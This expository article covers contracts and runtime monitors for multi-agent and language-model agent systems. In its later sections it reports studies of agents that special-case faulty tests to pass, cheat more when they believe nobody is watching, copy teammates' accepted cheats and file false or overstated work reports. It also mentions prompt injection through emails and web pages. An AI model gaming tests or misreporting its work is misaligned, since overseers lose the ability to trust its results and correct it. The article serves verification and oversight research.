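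Two separate masks always allow a rectangle in this table, made up of the rows open to agent 1 and the columns open to agent 2. The three safe cells don't form a rectangle, so no pair of masks can allow exactly those three. The largest safe rectangles are the top row and the left column. The left column contains the best action, but the agents can use it only if agent 2 gives up choosing 1. Adalat and colleagues write this as the obligation "agent 2 always chooses 0", which lets agent 1's mask include both of its actions.

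Adalat and colleagues describe an earlier method by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis that starts from one safe pair of actions and enlarges each mask as long as every combination stays safe. In this example, it would find the left column if it enlarged agent 1's mask first, and the top row otherwise. Both are safe, but only one allows the highest reward, so a good method also has to choose between safe rectangles.

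### Checking all the promises at once

In the general method, each agent guarantees that it will meet a local obligation, which is a safety property, and assumes that all the other agents will meet theirs. This is the pattern of the unrestricted circular rule, so the method needs something more to be sound.

Adalat and colleagues use a check of the whole set of obligations. They first require that the obligations together imply the safety property wanted for the team. A program then combines a model of the environment with one monitor per obligation, which records whether the agents have already broken it, and works through the combined states:

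1. Start with the set of all combined states.
2. Remove every state in which some obligation has failed.
3. Remove every state that has no safe rectangle of actions. A rectangle is safe if it offers each agent at least one action and every combination of the offered actions leads to a state still in the set, however the environment responds.
4. Repeat the third step until there is nothing left to remove.

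The surviving states form a greatest fixed point, like "always *p*". If the system's initial state survives, the set of obligations passes. The program then picks one safe rectangle for each surviving state and gives each agent its side of the rectangle as a mask.

The soundness proof is another induction over steps. The initial state is in the surviving set, and from any state in the set, every combination of permitted actions leads to a state in the set. No obligation has failed in any of these states, so a first breach never occurs.

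Unlike the rules of Abadi and Lamport and of McMillan, this check needs no delay and no order among claims, because the program tries every combination of simultaneous actions. The check also works regardless of which agent could cause a breach. In one test task, an agent's obligation is that its reserved route stays clear, although a teammate can block the route and the agent can't make the teammate leave. An ordinary mask for the agent can't enforce this obligation, but the joint check can remove the blocking move from the teammate's mask.

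The agents don't communicate while they act, so each one must be able to determine its current mask from its own observations and the set of obligations in force. Passing the fixed-point check does not establish this, and Adalat and colleagues state it as a separate condition.

### Six tasks and fifteen algorithms

Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. They compared fifteen algorithmic variants: eight learning methods with no shield, five with ordinary shields, and two with shields based on obligations. For each task on which they tried a variant, they trained it three times, for a million steps each time.

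In the Pressure Plate task, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The safety property is that, until it reaches the goal, the runner must always have a way back through any door it has entered. If the runner's mask is built without assumptions about the other agents, it must keep the runner out of the doorways, because a holder could step off a plate at any moment. If each holder is obliged to stay on its plate until the runner reaches the goal, the mask can let the runner through.

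In three of the tasks, ordinary masks could enforce the safety property, but the obligations led to a higher reward, close to that of a team with a central controller and a central shield. In the other three, which include Pressure Plate, no set of ordinary masks could enforce the full property. The results are reward curves, and the claim that the agents stayed safe rests on the theorem.

A program finds the obligations by trying combinations of short formulas. For a line of cars that must keep a safe distance, 22 of the 12,001 sets it considered passed, and for a foraging task, 390 of 4,097 did. During training, another program tries the sets that passed and increasingly favours those under which the team gets the most reward. It changes the set only between episodes, so every episode is safe throughout. The set with the largest masks isn't always the best, since a stricter one can make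 it easier for the agents to learn to coordinate.

Adalat and colleagues prove that if some set in the library permits the team's best safe strategy, the team can in principle still perform as well with the shields as it safely could without them. They don't prove that the selection program will end up choosing that set.

For two warehouse robots, 16 sets of obligations passed, and none was stricter than the team's own safety property. The improvement over ordinary masks in that task therefore seems to come from choosing the masks jointly, without extra obligations.

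### The cost of checking agents together

With this method, an engineer can no longer check components separately, which was the main advantage of the earlier circular rules. The program builds the joint states of the environment and all the monitors, so the state explosion returns. The test tasks were small, with two or three learning agents and grids as small as 5×5. Training with obligations took about as long as training with ordinary shields (0.73 hours against 0.77 for one method on the car task), but these times exclude the search for obligations and the checking.

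In return, Maier's theorem about separate checks doesn't apply.

The check also needs a finite model of the environment that includes every possible outcome, though the probabilities don't have to be accurate. If a real robot can slip sideways and the model omits that move, the theorem doesn't apply to the robot.

Some modularity remains because the check covers only the masks, not the strategies agents learn within them. A designer can retrain or replace an agent without repeating the check, but must check the whole set again after adding a robot or changing an obligation.

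### Putting the agents in order

The closest earlier method, by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), avoids circular reasoning. As Adalat and colleagues describe it, the method applies the one-way chain to shields by putting the agents in an order and letting each one rely only on the guarantees of those before it. Training can follow the same order, so each agent can learn alongside the finished behaviour of the agents it relies on. The designer has to supply the local guarantees, whereas Adalat and colleagues search for them.

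An order is enough for both examples above. Agent 2 can promise to choose 0 without any help from agent 1, and agent 1 can then rely on that promise. The plate holders can promise to stay where they are, and the runner can then rely on them. A circle is more natural when the roles change, as with two warehouse robots that must make way for each other at different times. The fifteen variants don't include Brorholt and co-authors' method, so the experiments don't show how much reward circular reliance adds beyond what an order can achieve.

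*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* doesn't allow simultaneous mutual reliance either. It divides a team's task into events and has the agents bring about one event at a time, while the other agents stay idle and are assumed not to interfere. In its example, a rook presses one plate while a knight that is already in place stays on another, so each event relies on earlier ones. The method doesn't block an agent that is about to fail. It continues training until each agent's measured success rate is high enough or the training budget runs out. The teams completed every final test in three benchmarks, but the success rates are estimates from trial runs, not worst-case bounds. The paper leaves running several contracts at once for future work.

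### Monitoring a language model's tool calls

Nobody has a finite model of everything that a language-model agent might read or write. Such an agent affects the world mainly through tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as to issue a refund or send an email. A filter on these calls can block one before it has any effect.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents a system of this kind called ContrAgent. Each contract pairs a guarantee about the agent's calls with an assumption about the agent's environment, which includes tool results, user messages and the permissions the agent has received. For example, a contract might require approval before any refund and limit refunds to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a $50 refund, the monitor rejects the call and returns an explanation, so the agent can try something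 else. The monitor uses fixed rules and no language model, so the same history always gets the same verdict.

The monitor can also require a particular call to come next and reject anything else, but it can't enforce a promise to do something eventually. For example, if the agent has to send a confirmation after each refund, the duty stays pending until the session ends. ContrAgent then reminds the agent and records a failure if the confirmation never comes.

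Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven areas such as banking and healthcare. Some of the tasks are ones that the company's procedure forbids. With 40 tasks in each area, the averages were:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the agent doesn't see the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
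| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker language model, written instructions blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The share of permitted tasks completed under ContrAgent fell to 68%, because a monitor can't make an agent more capable.

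The other three tests used recorded runs. In one, attackers had hidden instructions in the emails and web pages that agents read. Xiao and colleagues calculated that contracts written without knowledge of the attacks would have cut the attackers' success rate against GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1%. This estimate may be optimistic, because the contracts' lists of legitimate recipients came partly from the benchmark's descriptions of the tasks. Across all 22 models tested, most of the attacks that got through involved no malicious tool call, so the monitor had nothing to block.

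The results depend on the contracts expressing the intended policy. A language model drafted the contracts and people reviewed them. Xiao and colleagues also assume that the surrounding software reports every call and result faithfully.

Abadi and Lamport's objection to the plain conditional applies to ContrAgent's scoring of finished runs, which excuses the agent if the assumption failed at any point, even if the agent had already broken its guarantee. During live enforcement, a later failure of the assumption can't excuse the agent, because the monitor blocks the first event that permanently violates either the assumption or the guarantee. The monitor can also withhold a tool's result that violates an assumption, but it can't undo what the tool has already done.

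ContrAgent treats other agents as part of the environment, and Xiao and colleagues leave combining contracts across agents to future work. Their software tests whether all the contracts in a library can hold together, but passing that test wouldn't justify agents relying on each other. "*c* is eventually 1" and "*d* is eventually 1" can also hold together, yet the copying processes satisfy neither.

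Two monitored agents could still rely on each other if each agent's monitor can enforce that agent's guarantee alone. For example, a monitor can enforce "this agent never refunds more than $42" by checking only that agent's calls. This guarantee doesn't depend on any assumption about the other agent, so two agents with guarantees like this can rely on each other without circular reasoning. The difficult guarantees are those that one agent's monitor can't enforce alone, such as a limit on what two agents spend together.

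### Demanding a proof for every call

ContrAgent's rules have to be simple enough for a program to decide immediately. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) removes this restriction by making the agent prove that each call is safe. The agent works inside a sealed environment, the Airlock, and can act on the world only through the tools that the Airlock controls. With each call it must submit a proof, written in a formal language that a computer can check, and the Airlock carries out the call only if the proof is correct. Finding a proof can be hard, but the untrusted agent does that work. The Airlock only has to check the proof, which is comparatively easy.

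In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7, and lets the passport go only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating yet, so there is no proof that the booking meets the contract, and it is blocked. Later the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to another address. That call also fails for lack of a proof, so the Airlock doesn't have to detect that the email is an attack.

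A correct proof must show that the contract's conditions hold throughout the call, in every case that the tool's model allows and for everything the agent can't see. The proof must also allow for delay because, as in the handshake, the world can change after the agent reads the state and before its call runs. The agent states how many of the Airlock's control steps may pass in between, and proves that the call is safe after any number up to that limit. If more steps than that pass first, the call doesn't run.

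Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold at every instant from its start until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. They use induction over the Airlock's operations. The base case holds because a start-up step activates the contract only in a state that satisfies the conditions. This safety guarantee doesn't mean that the family gets its trip, but a contract with a deadline does ensure that either payment or cancellation begins in time.

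None of the assumptions concerns the agent's honesty, but they are demanding:

- The proof checker accepts only correct proofs, and the Airlock runs as designed.
- The model of each tool covers everything that can happen while the tool runs, including changes that other people cause.
- The Airlock's records match the world, and the contract's conditions really do protect what the parties care about.
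- The agent has no way of acting except through the Airlock.

Ciliberto and colleagues checked their definitions and proofs by computer, but report no practical trial. They leave open whether agents can find the proofs in time and with an acceptable amount of resources.

Ciliberto and colleagues' method for combining tools resembles the older rules more closely. Someone can verify a payment tool and a booking tool separately, then use them together if running either one changes the other's part of the world only in ways the other's model allows. For example, a merchant may charge an earlier payment during a booking if the payment tool's model includes such charges. They connect this condition with the work of Jones and of Abadi and Lamport. The condition lets tools rely on each other, but the paper covers only one acting agent and leaves several agents with shared resources to a second paper.

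### Two agents with one budget

A shared budget illustrates the problem that extension would have to solve. Suppose two agents, each in its own Airlock, share a €2,000 budget. They have spent €400 so far, and at the same moment each proposes a €900 booking. Either booking alone would bring the total to €1,300, but both would bring it to €2,200, which is over the limit. This is the same as the earlier two-agent example, with "book" in place of 1.

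Each agent's model has to cover what the other might spend in the meantime. If the model allows any amount, neither agent can prove that any booking is safe, just as masks without assumptions left only the pair (0, 0). If instead each agent may spend at most €800 more, each Airlock can enforce its own agent's limit, and the total can't exceed €2,000. Neither limit depends on the other agent, so the reasoning isn't circular. But then neither agent can make the €900 booking, even if the other buys nothing.

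A single Airlock shared by both agents could allow one €900 booking and block the second. In the existing design for one agent, the Airlock runs calls one at a time, and every proof must start from a reading taken after the latest call. If the same rule applied to two agents, the second booking would need a proof that starts from €1,300, and no such proof exists. But every payment would then have to go through one central gate, which separate masks were meant to avoid.

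## Can language-model agents that rely on each other meet the conditions?

Suppose one language-model agent, the coder, writes changes to a program, and another, the reviewer, approves or rejects each change before it enters the main code. The program comes with tests, which run it and compare its output with the correct answers. The coder doesn't run them, because it assumes that the reviewer will catch any errors. The reviewer only skims each change, because it assumes that the coder has run the tests. Written as contracts, the arrangement looks like this:

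| Agent | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Coder | The reviewer catches every error. | No faulty change enters the main code. |
| Reviewer | The coder has run the tests on every change, and they passed. | No faulty change enters the main code. |

For simplicity, suppose that the tests reveal every fault. Each guarantee then follows from its assumption. But if the coder submits a faulty change without testing it and the reviewer approves it, both assumptions are false, so both agents have kept their contracts even though the fault is in the main code.

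Trying to establish either assumption leads in a circle. The reviewer catches every error only if the coder has run the tests, and the coder skips the tests because it relies on the reviewer. Two components that both guarantee that a display will never overflow have the same problem, since each can rely on the other to prevent the overflow.

The coder and the reviewer are an illustration, and the claims about their contracts are inferences from the rules of Abadi and Lamport and of McMillan that no one has measured. But researchers have measured how real agents behave in similar situations, and skipped checks are common. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a catalogue of failures in teams of language-model agents. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes MAST's data as more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven software frameworks. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists missing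 or incomplete verification as 8.2% of the failures and incorrect verification as another 9.1%. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) describes dialogues in which the agent that proposed an answer also confirms it, although its partner was supposed to work it out again. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also describes agents that agree too early and agents that ignore corrections.

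### A first duty that depends on nobody

To repair the arrangement, we can give the coder a duty that it must perform whatever the reviewer does, and have an ordinary program keep a record of it:

| Who | Duty | Relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Coder | Runs the tests on each version, and asks for a review only if they pass. | Nothing from the reviewer |
| Test runner (an ordinary program) | Writes the version, the time and the result in a log that neither agent can edit. | – |
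| Reviewer | Replies within ten minutes, and approves a version only if the log shows a pass for exactly that version. | The log entry |
| Coder | Answers every comment in a review before submitting the next version. | The previous review |

The agents still rely on each other, but the chain of reliance now has an end. The third version depends on the second review, which depends on the second version's test record, and so on back to the first version, which the coder had to test before any review existed.

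The new guarantee is also narrower than "no faulty change". It only keeps versions that fail their tests out of the main code, and real tests miss some faults. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that 59% of ten models' unsuccessful first attempts at coding tasks came after tests had passed on the agent's own machine.

The first duty also prevents a deadlock. If the tests are slow, the coder might wait for the reviewer's comments before running them, while the reviewer waits for the test results before reading the code. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), developers of such systems report circular dependencies between tasks, and workflows that stall while waiting for a person to respond. As with the waiting processes, a deadline would reveal the deadlock, but ending it would still require the coder to run the tests without waiting for the reviewer.

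Agents can also loop instead of waiting. In the MAST data, repeating completed steps causes 15.7% of failures, and not recognising that the task is finished causes 12.4%. But repetition is often harmless. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found it in 71% of one model's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. A contract could limit the number of review rounds, so that an endless loop would breach it at a definite step.

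### What a log can and cannot show

A sound circular proof needs every breach to happen at an identifiable step. For agents, this means that somebody reading a finite log must be able to point to the entry where an agent broke its promise. The promises in the example differ a great deal in this respect:

| Promise | When a log shows the breach |
|---|---|
| The coder asks for a review only after the tests pass. | At the request |
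| The reviewer replies within ten minutes. | When the ten minutes are over |
| The reviewer eventually replies. | Never, unless the session has a fixed end |
| The reviewer catches every error. | Only after somebody finds an error in another way |
| The coder doesn't write code just to satisfy a test. | At the edit, but recognising it takes judgement |

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) illustrates the last row. Ghosh gave agents programming tasks with tests that no correct program can pass, so every pass was a cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 such tasks, each time by adding a special case to its code that returned the answer the faulty test expected. The agents could not edit the log of their actions. Fixed rules applied to the evidence kept outside the agents' reach caught 27 of the 55 cheats in the study, while a language model that read the full record caught all 55. A log can therefore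 contain clear evidence of a breach that simple rules miss. A guarantee of "no special cases" would then depend on a language model as judge, though the one in this study wrongly flagged only 5 of 202 honest runs.

When Ghosh asked the agents for a final report, they admitted the special case in all 55 cheats. Without that request, Sonnet and the larger Opus model mentioned it in none of their 52 cheats. Making a report part of the coder's contract may therefore help.

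But an agent's report is poor evidence that the tests passed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. It also examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent reported that a fix was running in production and "healthy", but the successful health check was for an older version. Another reported "Done" after passing 225 tests and uploading its work to the wrong place.

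*AgentSWE* (2026) describes four reports in which an agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. A judge that reads only the report can miss this. In a case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent invented a validation step for a research report, and a language model gave the report full marks without comparing it with the code.

A reviewer who reads "the tests passed" therefore needs evidence that the coder didn't write. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a message format that supplies it. A service outside the agent's control logs the agent's actions and signs the entries, and each claim in a message comes with the entries that support it. The receiver's software classifies each claim as proven, unproven or failed, and never counts a claim as proven if only the agent's own word supports it.

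In an experiment with 926 messages, 712 of them false, the receiver accepted 10 of the false ones. Under the plain version of A2A, a common protocol for messages between agents, it would have accepted all 712. In all 10 mistakes, the sender cited tests that had passed before the code changed and began failing them. The repaired contract therefore requires a pass for the exact version under review.

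The format can't prove that something did not happen, because the sender chooses which entries to attach. If the contract also required that no test had failed since the last pass, the reviewer would have to read the full log instead of the entries the coder selected.

### Turns supply a delay, but shared files can remove it

If the coder and the reviewer take turns, they have the delay that the rules require. At turn 6 the reviewer can rely on the test record from turn 5 to reach a verdict, and at turn 7 the coder can rely on that verdict to write the new version. But the delay helps only an agent that relies on what has already happened. In the original arrangement, the coder relied at turn 5 on a review due at turn 6, and none of the sound rules lets a proof about one step assume a claim about a later one.

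Agents that work in parallel on shared files don't have clearly separated turns. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) describes an agent's work as three phases: it reads shared data, generates text for seconds or minutes, and then writes. In one of Khan's examples, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and begins to draft a flight booking. Meanwhile, the traveller changes the date to 21 June, and the agent books a flight for 14 June even though nothing has malfunctioned.

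Something similar could happen in the review if the coder saves version 8 while the reviewer is still reading version 7. If the system responds to the reviewer's approval by taking whatever is in the shared file, version 8 enters the main code without a test or a review. The sender in the handshake runs the same risk, but the gap between its check and its write is a tiny fraction of a second.

Khan measured how often agents acted on outdated values in 300 sessions with GPT-4o. The rates were 1%, 35% and 100% for three kinds of work, but Khan had designed the first and last to be extreme, so the figures don't show how common the problem is in practice. Khan also reproduced a case from real software, ByteDance's agent application deer-flow, in which one agent's update silently erased another's.

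Preventing agents from acting on outdated data can add little overhead. One method lets agents work freely and rejects a write if anything the agent read has changed in the meantime. It used about 8% more tokens on one workload and made no clear difference on the others. Locking the data while an agent works raised the cost more, to as much as 1.6 times the normal level with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the repaired contract, version numbers provide this protection for the main code, as long as an approval of version 7 applies only to version 7.

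### Does each agent control what it promises?

In a sound circular proof, each output belongs to exactly one component, so only one component can be responsible for any breach. Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent, a monitor for tool calls, similarly separates the facts that an agent's own actions determine from those that its environment determines.

By this division, the coder can promise to run the tests and not to ask for a review until they pass, but it can't promise that they will pass. These promises are useful only if the coder can't edit the tests. Neither agent alone can guarantee that no faulty change enters the main code, because that depends on both of them.

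The promise "the reviewer catches every error" has a different defect, because the reviewer can't keep it just by choosing to. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes agents that honestly promise too much because they misjudge their own abilities. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), language models judging whether code did what its description required rejected some correct code and accepted some faulty code.

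A small test of automatic review found no benefit. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) used a model from another provider to review attempts at 12 programming issues. Four of the 40 completed attempts passed hidden tests, and all four had already passed before the review. The experiment is too small to show that review by language models is useless, according to the paper.

The coder and reviewer might also make the same mistakes, particularly if they run on the same model. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed attempts at engineering simulations in which agents had checked their own work. In 71 of them, the code and the calculation meant to check it shared an error or an untested assumption. A single agent wrote and checked the code in that experiment, but two copies of a model could also share errors. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that agents running on the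 same model tend to fail on the same tasks.

### Proof for every message, or only a sample?

The premises of a circular rule must cover every environment that satisfies the assumption. For the coder, this would mean proving that it always tests before asking for a review, whatever comments the reviewer sends and whatever the shared files contain. Nobody can list all these texts, so testers can only try a sample, and there is no known method for proving such a property of a large language model.

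*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that a sample can be very misleading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design, sample size and predictions of each in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna. As in Ghosh's study, the agents had programming tasks with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade special cases and told agents to stop and explain the problem if they couldn't complete the task.

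When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each teammate's code, which the system automatically marked "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout, so testing an agent alone would have revealed little about how it would behave in such a team.

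Even messages that the contract permits can change an agent's behaviour. The contract should arguably exclude a record that contains a cheat, since a teammate has already broken a guarantee. But in another experiment, agents saw six teammates whose honest code had failed the faulty test. None of these teammates had broken a rule, yet 14% of the agents cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record.

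Messages can also lose information. Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that routine summaries and memory notes often drop the label "unverified" from a claim, and that agents that receive the claim without the label accept it far more often.

Typed messages, which have a fixed form, make the problem smaller. Suppose a request for review may contain only a version number and the number of a log entry, and a verdict may only be "approve" or "reject". An ordinary program could then compare the numbers with the log and refuse any version without a pass. An engineer can prove that this program is correct for every message it may receive, because the messages have so few possible forms. The proof would cover the program and not the agents, and the reviewer's comments on the code would still be free text. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) similarly checks each message from negotiating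 agents against fixed conditions while the system runs, without trying to prove anything about all possible states.

### An agent that expects its partner to fail

Abadi and Lamport showed that the plain conditional, "guarantee if assumption", gives a circuit no useful freedom to break its guarantee before its environment breaks the assumption, because the circuit's behavior can't depend on what the environment is about to do.

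A language-model agent can make a good guess about what another agent will do. After a hundred reviews, the coder might have learned that the reviewer approves everything. It could then skip the tests at turn 5, expecting the reviewer to approve the change unread at turn 6. Under the plain conditional, the coder would not be in violation, because the reviewer's later failure excuses its earlier one.

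The coder's guess could be wrong, and a component that met its contract in every environment would never take the risk. But developers select and train agents by how well they do with their actual partners, so the coder may never have faced a reviewer that checks. Under the one-step-longer specification, the coder is in breach as soon as it asks for a review without a test, whatever happens at turn 6, because the reviewer had kept its promises up to turn 5. The choice between the two forms could therefore matter a good deal for agents, though it hardly matters for circuits.

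Some indirect evidence suggests that agents respond to what they expect a check to do. Vaid told 68 lone agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, and 30 of them cheated. Of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and were not told this, 4 cheated. In Ghosh's study, Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 tasks under the normal instructions. The number fell to 8 when Ghosh added a sentence saying that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and to 6 when the added sentence was "This session is recorded".

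However, an instruction not to write special cases, with no mention of anyone watching, reduced the number to 1. The agents may have been responding to reminders of the rule rather than to their chances of being caught.

### After the first accepted cheat

A circular contract places no requirement on the agents after a breach. Suppose every coder in a team guarantees not to cheat, on the assumption that the other coders don't. Once one coder's cheat is in the record, the others' assumption is false, and they can do anything without breaking their contracts. All the agents that copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments would have kept such a contract. The per-step bound on breaches doesn't protect against this either, because it only estimates how long a system will run before the first breach.

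The outcome then depends on how the agents respond to each other's failures, and Vaid found that rejecting cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line stated that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance and penalised the agent responsible. Vaid suggests that agents may copy because an "accepted" label acts as permission, because the code itself shows a method that works, or both.

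Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first programming problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of the time for the others. On a second problem, however, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

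Warnings reduced cheating if they came before the system marked a cheat as accepted. When the record contained one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. With one warning from an honest teammate in the team's chat, 12 did, and with two warnings, 2 did. When the warning came after the cheat had been marked as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated.

Habits formed in one task could also affect the next. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. This happened even though the new record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared.

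These experiments are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports a case in which nobody planted a cheat. A hundred agents were proving theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One of them found that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols, and the checker accepted the proof. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

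The remedy is to add a second guarantee to the contract that doesn't depend on the other agents: "I never write a special case for a test, whatever is in the record." Some models already behave this way. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's trials. However, those trials covered one kind of task and don't prove that the guarantee always holds. Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

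Vaid proposes that the system around the agents should mark work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see, and should give honest agents a way to have an acceptance reversed. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but nobody has tested this.

### Independent checks

The most promising results come from systems in which the reviewer doesn't need to trust the coder. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a separate model reads the description of a problem and the proposed change, then writes a new test. The system first runs the test on the old code. If the test fails because of the reported problem, it can detect that problem, so the system runs it on the changed code. In one example, uploaded files were getting the wrong access permissions. The test failed on the old code and passed on the new, so the system accepted the change without asking a language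 model for a verdict. When such a test is inconclusive, a small model with 8 billion parameters decides from the results.

This check doesn't depend on whether the coder ran any tests, so it breaks the circle. It still partly depends on the coder, because the model that writes the test sees the coder's change and could adopt the coder's misunderstanding of the problem. Running the test on the old code catches a test that would pass whatever the coder did, but not one that accepts a wrong solution.

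Software can also compare an agent's report with the record of what the agent did. Yang and colleagues built a detector that looks for the typical errors they had found, such as crediting a result to the wrong version. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims in their sample of reports, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same language model caught 60% when given only a general request to find such claims.

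With these additions, the guarantee that no untested version enters the main code would depend on the test runner, the log and the program that compares version numbers. An engineer can verify all three by conventional means because none contains a language model. The reviewer would still look for faults that the tests miss, and developers could measure how often it finds them, but no other agent's contract should assume that it finds them all.

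### What is missing for systems of several agents

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. The survey found no general method for verifying a multi-agent system from proofs about its parts, and it lists assume-guarantee contracts between agents as an open problem. Such contracts are standard for ordinary concurrent systems, but nobody has worked out how to adapt them to agents whose outputs vary from run to run.

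Only two of the 38 studies verify systems with several agents, and both describe the whole system as a single machine, so they don't reason about the agents as separate parts running at the same time. None of the runtime monitors in the survey's cost comparison has results for more than one agent.

There are also limits in principle on checking what a group of agents can bring about by acting together. Logicians have a language for statements of this kind, and a computer can check them efficiently if every agent can see the complete state of the system. But no algorithm can settle every case if agents remember everything they have observed and have information that the others can't see. Dantas and colleagues consider this the realistic situation, because language-model agents don't see each other's reasoning.

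Most of the evidence in the field is weak. Dantas and colleagues gave their lowest evidence rating to seven of the nine main claims they graded, usually because the evidence came from one study in a narrow domain. In one such study, a monitor could block 94% of unsafe actions, but agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely in most settings because they found other unsafe routes. The survey itself is also limited, because one person selected the studies and a later check found ten suitable ones that the search had missed.

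Verifying the protocol that governs the agents' messages is one part of the problem that Dantas and colleagues do consider manageable. A computer can check every permitted order of messages for deadlocks and for ways an agent could gain permissions it shouldn't have. For the coder and the reviewer, this could show that the protocol never leaves each waiting for the other, provided both send the required messages on time.
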